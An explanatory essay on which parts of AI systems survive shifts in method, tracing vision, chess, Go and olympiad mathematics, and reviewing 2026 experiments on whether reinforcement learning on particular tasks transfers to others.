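In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs sorted by what they show. Its annual contest, which began in 2010, had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image and was correct if any of them was right. The winners of the first two years used hand-designed features. The best known of these, SIFT, describes a patch of an image by the directions in which brightness changes across it. A fairly simple classifier then learned to label images from these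 descriptions.

The winners of the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2010 and 2011 used hand-made features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant had stopped using hand-made features.

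The data set that made AlexNet possible came from the period of hand-made features, as did the chips used to train it. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which people bought mainly for playing video games. In 1a3orn's view, the most important thing about AlexNet was its code for running on such chips, which allowed a much bigger network, rather than any particular algorithm. The design was also old, since Yann LeCun had trained similar networks on handwritten digits in 1989. These networks apply the same small filter at every position in the image, an operation called convolution, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

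Brooks used convolution as his first argument against Sutton, because it was a celebrated success of machine learning that had a human idea built in. He thought that making a network learn that idea for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation. A test came in 2020, when a team at Google cut images into squares and gave them to a transformer with almost nothing built in about how images work. Trained only on the contest images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with pretraining on 300 million images it matched or beat them. The built-in idea does save data, though less than Brooks thought, and enough data and computation can replace it, as Sutton argued.

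ImageNet also depends on knowledge that people entered by hand. Its categories come from WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings arranged in a hierarchy, which George Miller's group at Princeton began in 1985, only a year after Cyc began. WordNet was free, and people and programs could use it as a plain list of things and kinds of things without adopting a theory of reasoning. WordNet was a much more modest piece of knowledge engineering than Cyc, but it has been far more useful to later methods.

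### Chess: a small network in an old search

A chess program such as Stockfish has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search works through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, down to some depth. The evaluation gives each position reached at the end of these sequences a number, for example +1 if the program is about a pawn ahead. The search then works backwards from these numbers, assuming each player picks the best available move.

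Alpha-beta search saves time by skipping lines that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose one move guarantees the program a score of at least +0.5. If the program then finds that the opponent can answer a second move with a reply that leaves the program at −1, it can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't raise that move's score.

The search uses only one number from the evaluation for each position, so it works the same way whether that number comes from a formula or a neural network. For decades it came from a formula that experts wrote by hand, with terms for things like king safety and pawn structure. The obstacle to using a network was speed, since the search evaluates millions of positions a second.

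In August 2020 the developers added a network design called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes. The first version had about 41,000 yes-or-no inputs for each side, one for every combination of that side's king square, another piece and that piece's square. At most 30 of them are on in any position. Each input has a column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are on. An ordinary move changes very little, so the program keeps the old total a and corrects it:

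$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{old square}} + w_{\text{new square}}$$

When a piece is captured, the program subtracts one more column, and when a king moves, it recomputes that side's total from scratch. The later layers are tiny, so the whole network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

Even so, the network cut search speed roughly in half, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Its better evaluation of positions more than made up for that. In a test of 60,000 games against the version with the formula, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 Elo rating points. NNUE had come from shogi, or Japanese chess, where Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018. *Stockfish NNUE* adds that the shogi programs using it had a search based on Stockfish's, so shogi programmers had already combined that search with NNUE before Stockfish did.

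Stockfish kept both the formula and the network for three years. Its developers deleted the formula in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the program's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula. Some of what the experts had put into it may well have survived its removal, because the early networks learned from scores that Stockfish's own search had produced, at first using the formula.

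People have since added chess knowledge through the inputs to Stockfish's neural network. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points respectively, but each also included other improvements, so the new inputs account for only part of the gains.

### Go: learning without human games

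DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's network on about 30 million positions from human games on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. The developers also gave the network hand-made inputs, such as whether a group of stones could escape capture. The network then improved by playing against itself, and AlphaGo used it in a tree search to choose moves.

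AlphaGo Zero, which the company described in 2017, had only the rules, the board and random weights. Its training repeats the same few steps:

1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result between −1 (loss) and 1 (win).
2. The program tries out 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network likes and moves that have gone well in the search so far. The share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because they come from looking ahead.
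3. It picks a move according to π, and goes on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 or −1.
4. Training changes the weights so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. Then the improved network plays more games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training reduces is

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The network thus learns to approximate the search's results without searching, and a better network gives the next search better starting estimates.

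AlphaGo Zero discarded both the human games and the hand-made features that earlier versions of AlphaGo had used. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, while the older program had used 48. DeepMind also trained the same network on human games for comparison. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

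AlphaZero then applied nearly the same procedure to chess and shogi as well as Go. In chess it passed Stockfish after four hours of training, using 5,000 chips to play the practice games, and in a match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish still used its hand-written formula then, so the result seemed to favor general methods. Volunteers later built Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of AlphaZero for chess, and shared its data freely. The developers of Stockfish 14 trained their network partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and for Stockfish 19 a Leela network rescored hundreds of billions. Stockfish now regularly wins the engine championships by combining its old kind of search with data from AlphaZero's method.

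In Go, too, developers brought back human knowledge to reduce computation. David Wu's KataGo of 2019 learned from self-play, like AlphaZero, but needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. Much of the reduction came from general improvements, and more came from features specific to Go, such as inputs that mark stones in danger.

### Data, tests and chips against encoded knowledge

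| Case and period of change | Kept | Discarded | Hand-built knowledge that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc to language models, 2010s | Test questions, some techniques and people | Axioms, inference engine | Almost none |
| Speech, 2011–2017 | Recordings, transcripts, tests | Dictionaries, states, old acoustic models | Mel scale |
| Translation, 2014–2017 | Parallel texts, BLEU | Phrase tables | Almost none |
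| Vision, 2012–2015 | ImageNet, gaming chips | SIFT and similar features | WordNet categories, convolution |
| Chess, 2020–2023 | Search, processors, testing system | Hand-written evaluation | Rules of thumb in the search, some network inputs |
| Go, 2016–2017 | Self-play, tree search, AI chips | Human games, hand-made inputs | Rules of the game |

Data, tests and general-purpose hardware mostly outlasted encoded knowledge. The clearest exception among the data was records of human Go games, which became unnecessary because a program can generate its own games and the rules determine who won. Nobody can generate correct French translations or photograph labels this way.

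The data that lasted was rarely raw. People had transcribed the calls, translated the debates and checked the photographs, so Brooks was right that a great deal of human knowledge went into systems that supposedly learned for themselves. But he was wrong, at least for reuse, to treat this work as equivalent to writing rules. His own example was colour constancy, people's ability to see a stop sign as red in any light. While a colour-constancy stage written for one vision program is fitted to that program, a photograph labelled "stop sign" works for SIFT, AlexNet and a transformer, because the label describes the task without specifying a method.

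The same reasoning explains most of the exceptions. Knowledge tended to survive when engineers placed it at the edge of a system, where it had a simple connection to the outside world or to another part. WordNet provides names for the things a vision system should recognise, and the mel scale is used to prepare sound before any learning starts. Alpha-beta search survived because it needs only a single number from the evaluation function. Knowledge in the middle of a system, whether hand-written like Cyc's axioms or learned like the phrase tables, was usually discarded along with the method.

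Sutton describes the direction of change well for speech, vision and Go, but chess supports his argument less than he suggests. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue evaluated positions with roughly 8,000 features, many developed by chess experts, yet Sutton presents its 1997 victory as a triumph of search over human understanding. Sutton also claims that built-in knowledge eventually holds progress back. Sometimes it did, but the old speech recogniser labelled the data for its successor, and Stockfish's formula helped to train the network that replaced that formula.

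Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. The 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's practice games could do about 430,000 times as many operations per second as the fastest supercomputer of 1997, so AlphaZero's four hours of chess training would have taken that supercomputer about two centuries. This counts the AI chips' simple operations as equal to the supercomputer's more exact ones, and beating Deep Blue would have needed less training than beating Stockfish. Still, anyone who wanted a strong chess program in 1997 was right to ask experts for help.

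Brooks's forecasts about cost have been less accurate. He expected slower progress in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical, but companies kept increasing the computation they used, largely by spending more. He also feared that special chips would tie hardware to one network design, so that each new problem would need new hardware, but the graphics chips that ran convolutional networks later trained transformers.

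### Six cases chosen with hindsight

These cases are famous because a new method won. Nielsen mentions operating systems and pocket calculators, which people still build by hand with no sign of a bitter lesson. Many data sets from the same years helped nobody afterwards, and they don't appear in histories like this one. Success also favors methods that can use the data and chips already available, because they get quick results and attract researchers. Sara Hooker calls this advantage the hardware lottery in the case of chips. Methods that needed entirely new data and hardware may have failed for that reason and left no record, so the winners probably reused more than a typical new method would have.

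The records show what engineers reused, but not how much work this saved, because nobody built AlexNet without ImageNet or a neural translator without the old parallel texts for comparison.

In five of the six changes, the task stayed the same. Speech recognition still turned sound into words after 2017, so researchers could still use the existing recordings and tests, and the rules of chess did not change. A change from language models to another route could alter the system's inputs, its outputs and how researchers judge its success. Only the move from Cyc to language models was between routes to general AI, and it was also the one where the least carried over.

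## Does training a model on particular tasks make it more capable in general?

Transfer between tasks is easier to study than transfer between methods, because researchers can train a model on one set of tasks and test it on another. AI labs spend a lot of money on RL environments, which makes sense as a way to general AI only if training a model on spreadsheet tasks, for example, also makes it better at other things.

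### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that training models on particular tasks makes sense. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled by people who expected general AI within a few years and were also enthusiastic about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them beforehand to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. If models won't soon learn this way, he argued, general AI is not near.

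Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that part of her recent work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. The biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, so the model would need a training pipeline for that lab's macrophages and another for each small task that followed. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 300 training tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000, and no lab would pay that to sort the dots on its own slides.

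Patel sees the same problem in robotics. With a little practice, people can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Companies record people folding laundry in a thousand homes because no model learns as quickly as a human operator.

One reply is that it costs less to teach a common skill once than to have every deployed copy learn it. Suppose a training environment for a program costs $300,000, and a thousand companies would each lose $1,000 while the model learned that program on the job. Teaching it beforehand would save $700,000. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. He could have added that if AIs that learn on the job copy what they learn to one another, as he expects, only one company would have to lose the $1,000.

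Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied differently on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, arguing that RL may generalise much as pretraining does, and that training on a broad range of tasks may matter more than refinements to the RL itself. If so, no single environment has to be worth its price, because the general skill comes from the whole collection. Patel had already questioned the comparison with pretraining. Pretraining improved along a smooth, public trend over several orders of magnitude of computation, and nobody has published such a trend for RLVR. He cited an estimate by Toby Ord, pieced together from a few public charts, that RL would need about a million times more computation to give a boost like the one between two generations of GPT.

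Others say the narrow training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. Patel found that very implausible at the time.

### Where the dilemma is loose

"Pointless" is too strong for training that pays off quickly. A lab that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still profit from a training environment that pays for itself in one. Patel also takes the labs' purchases as evidence that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly, but a lab would probably buy environments whatever it expected, if only because its competitors do. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that on-the-job learning is near, an 80% chance that labs would buy environments if it is, and a 95% chance that they would if it isn't. Seeing labs buy environments would lower that person's estimate that on-the-job learning is near only to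 46%.

Whether general AI needs this kind of learning depends on the definition. Patel means AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work, and he is probably right that this would require it. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, storing new long-term memories counts for only a tenth of the score.

The dilemma also leaves out models that can learn on the job, but not as well as people. Patel expects this ability to develop gradually, with a first version from some lab in 2026 and human-level performance five to ten years later. A model that needs fifty examples where a person needs five would still benefit from knowing Excel in advance. Models can also already learn some things from examples in their prompts. The biologist could show a model twenty labelled dots from her own slides without a training pipeline, though it might not become as reliable as she is.

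The weakest step in Patel's argument is the assumption that training on particular tasks doesn't make a model a better learner. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt is a reason to doubt this. If practice in hundreds of environments made a model better at handling unfamiliar ones, skill-by-skill training could produce the learner Patel wants. But someone would have to build an environment for every slide in every lab if a model learned only the task it practiced in each one. The dilemma therefore depends on how much learning transfers between tasks.

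Better scores across many tests are poor evidence of transfer. Patel quotes Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, who points out that labs spend billions of dollars paying experts to write questions and answers that target exactly the abilities being tested. A lab could raise every score this way without any transfer, so useful experiments exclude the test tasks from training.

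### Office work that improved coding

The most encouraging result for the labs comes from Surge AI, which sells them training data. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion weights, of which it uses about 10 billion at a time. Of 403 usable tasks, they trained it on 363 and held back 40. The tasks covered 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web search and file handling, but none involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checked the finished files against a list of criteria.

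The model rarely solved these tasks even in four attempts, so RL had too few successes to reward. Mehta and colleagues therefore had another open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the 363 training tasks, kept 3,000 of its best attempts and trained Qwen to imitate them. They then ran RL on the same tasks. The reward was the share of criteria that the model met. If it met fewer than half, it could earn a minimum reward for effort, made up of 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An attempt that met no criteria could still earn 0.40.

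They then tested the model on five outside benchmarks. The table's last column gives the net fall in failures, which is the gain divided by the share of tasks the model had failed before.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-back tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | 19% |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 12% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 12% |
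| BFCL-V4 (calling functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real code) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 5% |

Every score rose, and the reduction in failures was generally smaller on tests less like the training. Toolathlon is the closest match among the outside tests, since the Surge team modelled their collection on it and reused some of its tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, the score rose 5.8 points, or about 42 of 731 tasks. Luck in the choice of tasks would change that gain by roughly two points, so it doesn't easily explain the result. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model solved only two or three more of the 89 tasks, and the test was not entirely new because the training included some command-line work.

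Mehta and colleagues examined how training had changed the way the model worked. In one Toolathlon task, the original model inverted a conversion rate and reported rates above 100%, while the trained model first worked out the order of the two events. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Testing code was not part of the reward. Checking one's work is useful in both office work and coding, so it is plausible that a habit of this kind carried over.

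It is less clear what taught the model this habit. Qwen spent the first stage imitating Kimi, and may have picked up Kimi's general way of working from those 3,000 attempts. If so, the habit transferred from another model as much as from office tasks. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge says the reasoning data that labs add before RL now takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state. Surge's experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages, and the minimum reward for effort may have taught the model mainly to keep trying and finish. Surge also did only one training run, so nobody knows how much a second would differ, and the company has an interest in the result.

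Mehta and colleagues also ran RL on the 363 tasks a second and third time, but the model got worse. They suspect, but didn't test, that more varied tasks would help more than repetition, which fits Amodei's reply.

### Training in one environment at a time

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, got nearly the opposite result with less varied training in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, with RL in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three, repeating each experiment three times. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (finding a product that fits a description), Sokoban (pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks).

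The base model could hardly do anything in SciWorld, so for one set of runs they first warmed it up with supervised examples from every environment except Sokoban. These are the success rates in those runs, in percent:

| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm-up only) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
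| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly in each environment it was trained in, but all twelve scores in the other environments fell. Scores in untrained environments dropped by an average of 6.7 points after training in ALFWorld, 4.7 after WebShop, 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after SciWorld. The model uses the same weights for every task, so a change that helps with one can hurt performance on others.

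Training in one environment can hurt performance in another even when their subject matter is similar. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, a larger drop than training in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, caused. Liu and colleagues think two other properties matter, which are how much information the model has to read at each step (about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and around 3,000 in the rest) and how much planning a task takes (WebShop required the least). With only four environments, many other explanations would fit this ordering equally well. The researchers did rule out one of them, that ALFWorld did the most harm because the model learned the most there. When they trained the model longer in Sokoban, until it had gained 68 points, its scores elsewhere fell by an average of 4.7 points,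 still less than they fell after a 61-point gain in ALFWorld.

They also tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training runs, so that the model had to pick out what mattered. In the runs that began with the warm-up, this raised the combined scores in untrained environments by 7% after ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban, compared with training on the plain text. But only one of the nine scores ended up higher than before any RL, so the added text reduced the damage from training but produced very little new skill.

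The supervised warm-up reduced the harm that training on one task did to performance on other tasks the warm-up covered, but increased the harm to Sokoban, which it left out. Sokoban training cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. WebShop training barely changed the Sokoban score without the warm-up, but cut it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

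Letting the model reason step by step before each action mattered even more in some cases. After ALFWorld training with reasoning, it succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks. Without reasoning, it succeeded on 1%, although it still did well in ALFWorld. A model that acts without reasoning first can apparently rely on shortcuts that work in only one environment.

These results don't contradict Surge's, because the two experiments differ in many ways. Surge used a model fifteen times as large and 27 categories of task, and trained a small set of added weights instead of changing all the model's weights, a technique that tends to cause less forgetting. Any of these could explain the different results. Liu and colleagues do show that gains in one environment can come with losses elsewhere, which a lab will miss if it tests a model only on the tasks it was trained on.

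### Checkable answers and open-ended ones

RLVR doesn't suit many useful tasks, such as conversation and writing. For these, developers usually train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. The two kinds of training are hard to compare because they normally differ in both the questions and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied these separately. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no post-training, and trained each version on 5,000 prompts.

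| Test | Before | Maths prompts, checked answers | Chat prompts, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder maths) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Training on maths with checked answers also improved conversation, but much less than chat training did. Neither more checkable questions nor a different reward alone closed the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on about 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, and training on maths prompts scored by the reward model reached only 34.3. The larger gain required both open-ended questions and a reward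 suited to them.

Another AI model assigns the chat scores, and they depend a lot on which model is used. With a Gemini model as judge, the AlpacaEval score was 8.9 after maths training and 21.9 after chat training. Chat training still scored higher, as it did in a model twice the size.

Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 chat prompts were enough to give most of the improvement on MATH500 and all of it on HumanEval. If chat prompts teach maths nearly as well as maths prompts do, then probably neither teaches much maths. It seems likelier that a little RL of any sort gets a model that has had none to use what it learned in pretraining. The model's reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. But a lab can get this kind of transfer easily only once, and it gives little indication of how much the ten-thousandth environment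 will add to a model that has already had a great deal of RL. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies, with no tools or long tasks.

### Domains that undo one another's gains

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, found less transfer and more conflict. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on maths, chat and instruction following, which means obeying exact requests such as a word limit. Maths training raised the maths average from 53.5 to 61.7 but lowered chat by 0.9 points and instruction following by 1.1. Chat training lowered the maths average by 1.9 points, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it raised maths scores considerably. The two teams used different prompts, reward models and amounts of training, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either result alone.

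Labs often train a model on one domain after another, and here later training reduced earlier gains. The instruction-following score rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in the stage that trained it, then fell to 36.9 after the chat stage and 36.7 after the maths stage, losing about a fifth of the gain.

Part of CARE-RL is a method for limiting this loss. After each stage, it records the main directions in which the weights moved. In later stages it splits every proposed change δ to a layer's weights into its components along those earlier directions, written Qᵢ, and a remainder that is unrelated to them. If sᵢ is how far the change goes along direction i, the change it actually makes is

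$$\tilde{\delta}=\delta_{\text{rest}}+1.2\sum_{s_i>0}s_iQ_i+0.2\sum_{s_i<0}s_iQ_i$$

A step in the same direction as earlier learning gets slightly bigger. A step that would go back 10 units along an old direction goes back only 2. The model can still learn freely in directions that the earlier stages didn't use.

This, together with a better reward model for chat, raised the average across all the tests to 50.7, from 48.3 with plain training in sequence. The best rival method reached 49.8. After all three stages, the model scored 62.9 in maths, compared with 61.7 for a version trained on maths alone, and 46.9 in chat, compared with 45.1 for a version trained on chat alone. However, it had also had three times as many prompts. So conflict between domains can be avoided, at least with three domains and a small model. But avoiding it takes deliberate engineering, and a general model needs far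 more than three skills.

### How far checkable skills have spread

By late 2026, AI agents had become very good at long tasks with a clear test of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. They argue that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verifiable results, which show the technology at its best. In their project CRUX, they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, but expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

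That is strong evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing, since these were their first results and they are only now planning to repeat the evaluation. The experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests one cause, because answer checking didn't reward the qualities that make an open-ended reply good. A reward model helped there, but the same remedy would be slow and expensive for research papers, which take an expert many hours to judge, while people can judge a chat reply in a minute. RL may also do some harm. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in the September discussion with Patel that models trained with RL keep returning to the same themes and character names in their stories.

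Unlike open-ended work, deciding whether a dot is a macrophage has a right answer, and a program could check it against the biologist's labels. But nobody will build a training environment for one lab's slides. Better rewards for open-ended work could therefore close the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe without helping Patel's biologist.

Her problem calls for learning on the job, which researchers hardly measure. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists lifelong learning among the abilities that current benchmarks largely miss. The four training experiments don't measure it either, because in each one the researchers tested the model only after training had ended and its weights were fixed.

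Patel (2026) has changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he expects it by 2030, through AI that improves AI, but still maintains that models are less productive at work because they lack basic ways of learning.

Developers who try to supply this ability report a trade-off. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary of the September discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said the coding company Cursor tests an updated version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. That works for one product with many users. But when developers use supervised training or distillation to make small updates for a single company or task, he said, the model begins to lose its general abilities after a few hundred updates. RL changes the weights much less, so it preserves more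 of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model eventually stops improving with continued training, which is why labs keep training new ones from scratch.

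## Do specialised systems and scaffolds outlast the next general model?

When a general model does a job badly, a developer can build a separate system for that job or put better software around the model. The next general model may then do the job without either. In olympiad mathematics, this whole sequence took a year.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

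AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind had a version of its Gemini language model translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million statements. A bad translation did little harm because it was usually still a statement AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

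The rest worked like AlphaZero, except that the network and the search chose proof steps instead of moves, and the network estimated how much of the proof remained instead of who would win. Lean rejected any invalid step. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variants and ran another round of reinforcement learning on those alone. Some of the olympiad problems took up to three days, while students get nine hours for all six. People also had to translate the problems into Lean.

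AlphaGeometry combined a deduction engine, which derived everything that followed from a diagram by fixed rules, with a language model that added to the diagram. In a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has equal angles opposite them, for example, the language model might mark the midpoint of the third side. Joining it to the opposite corner makes two triangles with matching sides, and the engine can then finish the proof. DeepMind trained the language model on 100 million synthetic examples. The first version, published in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems. The engine alone solved 14, and GPT-4 alone solved none.

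### General models catch up

In July 2025, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Alexander Wei of OpenAI said his team had relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, with no method specific to the task. Google's model, a version of Gemini, had some special preparation, including extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. But it no longer needed Lean, the proof search or the geometry engine.

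The specialised systems were improving too. Harmonic, a start-up, reached gold on the same 2025 problems with Aristotle, which combines a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists this result and several from the Putnam, a hard contest for university students. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the twelve Putnam problems of 2025, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve. Numina-Lean-Agent is the most informative of these because it is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with added tools for working in Lean. It equalled the best specialised system without any training of its own.

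Specialised and general systems both contributed to research results in 2026. Aristotle and AxiomProver each wrote Lean proofs for problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well computers can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that people were also using for office work, with the main ideas behind a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points.

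### The checker stays

Lean has outlasted the system that DeepMind built on it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. The start-up Math, Inc. used its system Gauss to write about 200,000 lines of Lean that check the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a detailed plan people had prepared for the 8-dimensional proof, but worked from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

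Developers also reuse Lean in training. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes using RLVR to train a language model to write whole proofs, which Lean checked. Volunteers have written more than 200,000 theorems into mathlib, Lean's main library, and any system that writes Lean can use them.

In geometry, too, the checker was more reusable than the training data. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a language-model agent that proposes constructions, tries them in a deduction engine and revises its plan. After training on only 13,000 examples, the agent solved 44 of 50 past olympiad problems, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2.

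A proof checker survives for the same reason that alpha-beta search survived in chess. It needs only a finished proof and returns a yes or no, however the proof was produced. Lean and mathlib began as projects to check software and mathematics, years before language models could write proofs. AlphaProof's search and trained network were much easier to replace because they belonged to one way of finding proofs.

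### Language models and robots

Robotics hasn't gone the same way so far. In March 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialised for reasoning about physical space, succeeded two to three times as often as the general Gemini 2.0 at controlling a robot from start to finish. Later that year, Andon Labs tested how well models could get a robot to pass someone the butter. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 40% and 37%, both ahead of Google's newer specialised model, Gemini ER 1.5, according to AllMind's *AI Robotics*. The tests were different, and 40% is a low score, but a specialised model's advantage in deciding what a robot should do evidently isn't secure.

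In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle the movement. Researchers at Nvidia and three universities had twelve leading models write programs to control robots. The Decoder reports that even the best models failed without human-designed building blocks, and that none matched human-written programs in a single attempt, though more computation narrowed the gap.

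Some of the software around a language model also carries over to robots. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) controlled robot arms with an unmodified agent framework made for software engineering. The agent tries something, looks at the result and adjusts its approach, much as it would when debugging a program. This method doesn't need the demonstrations of each task that robot-specific models usually require.

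Two results from November 2026 seem to show how far apart general language models and specialised robotics models are. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and said that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

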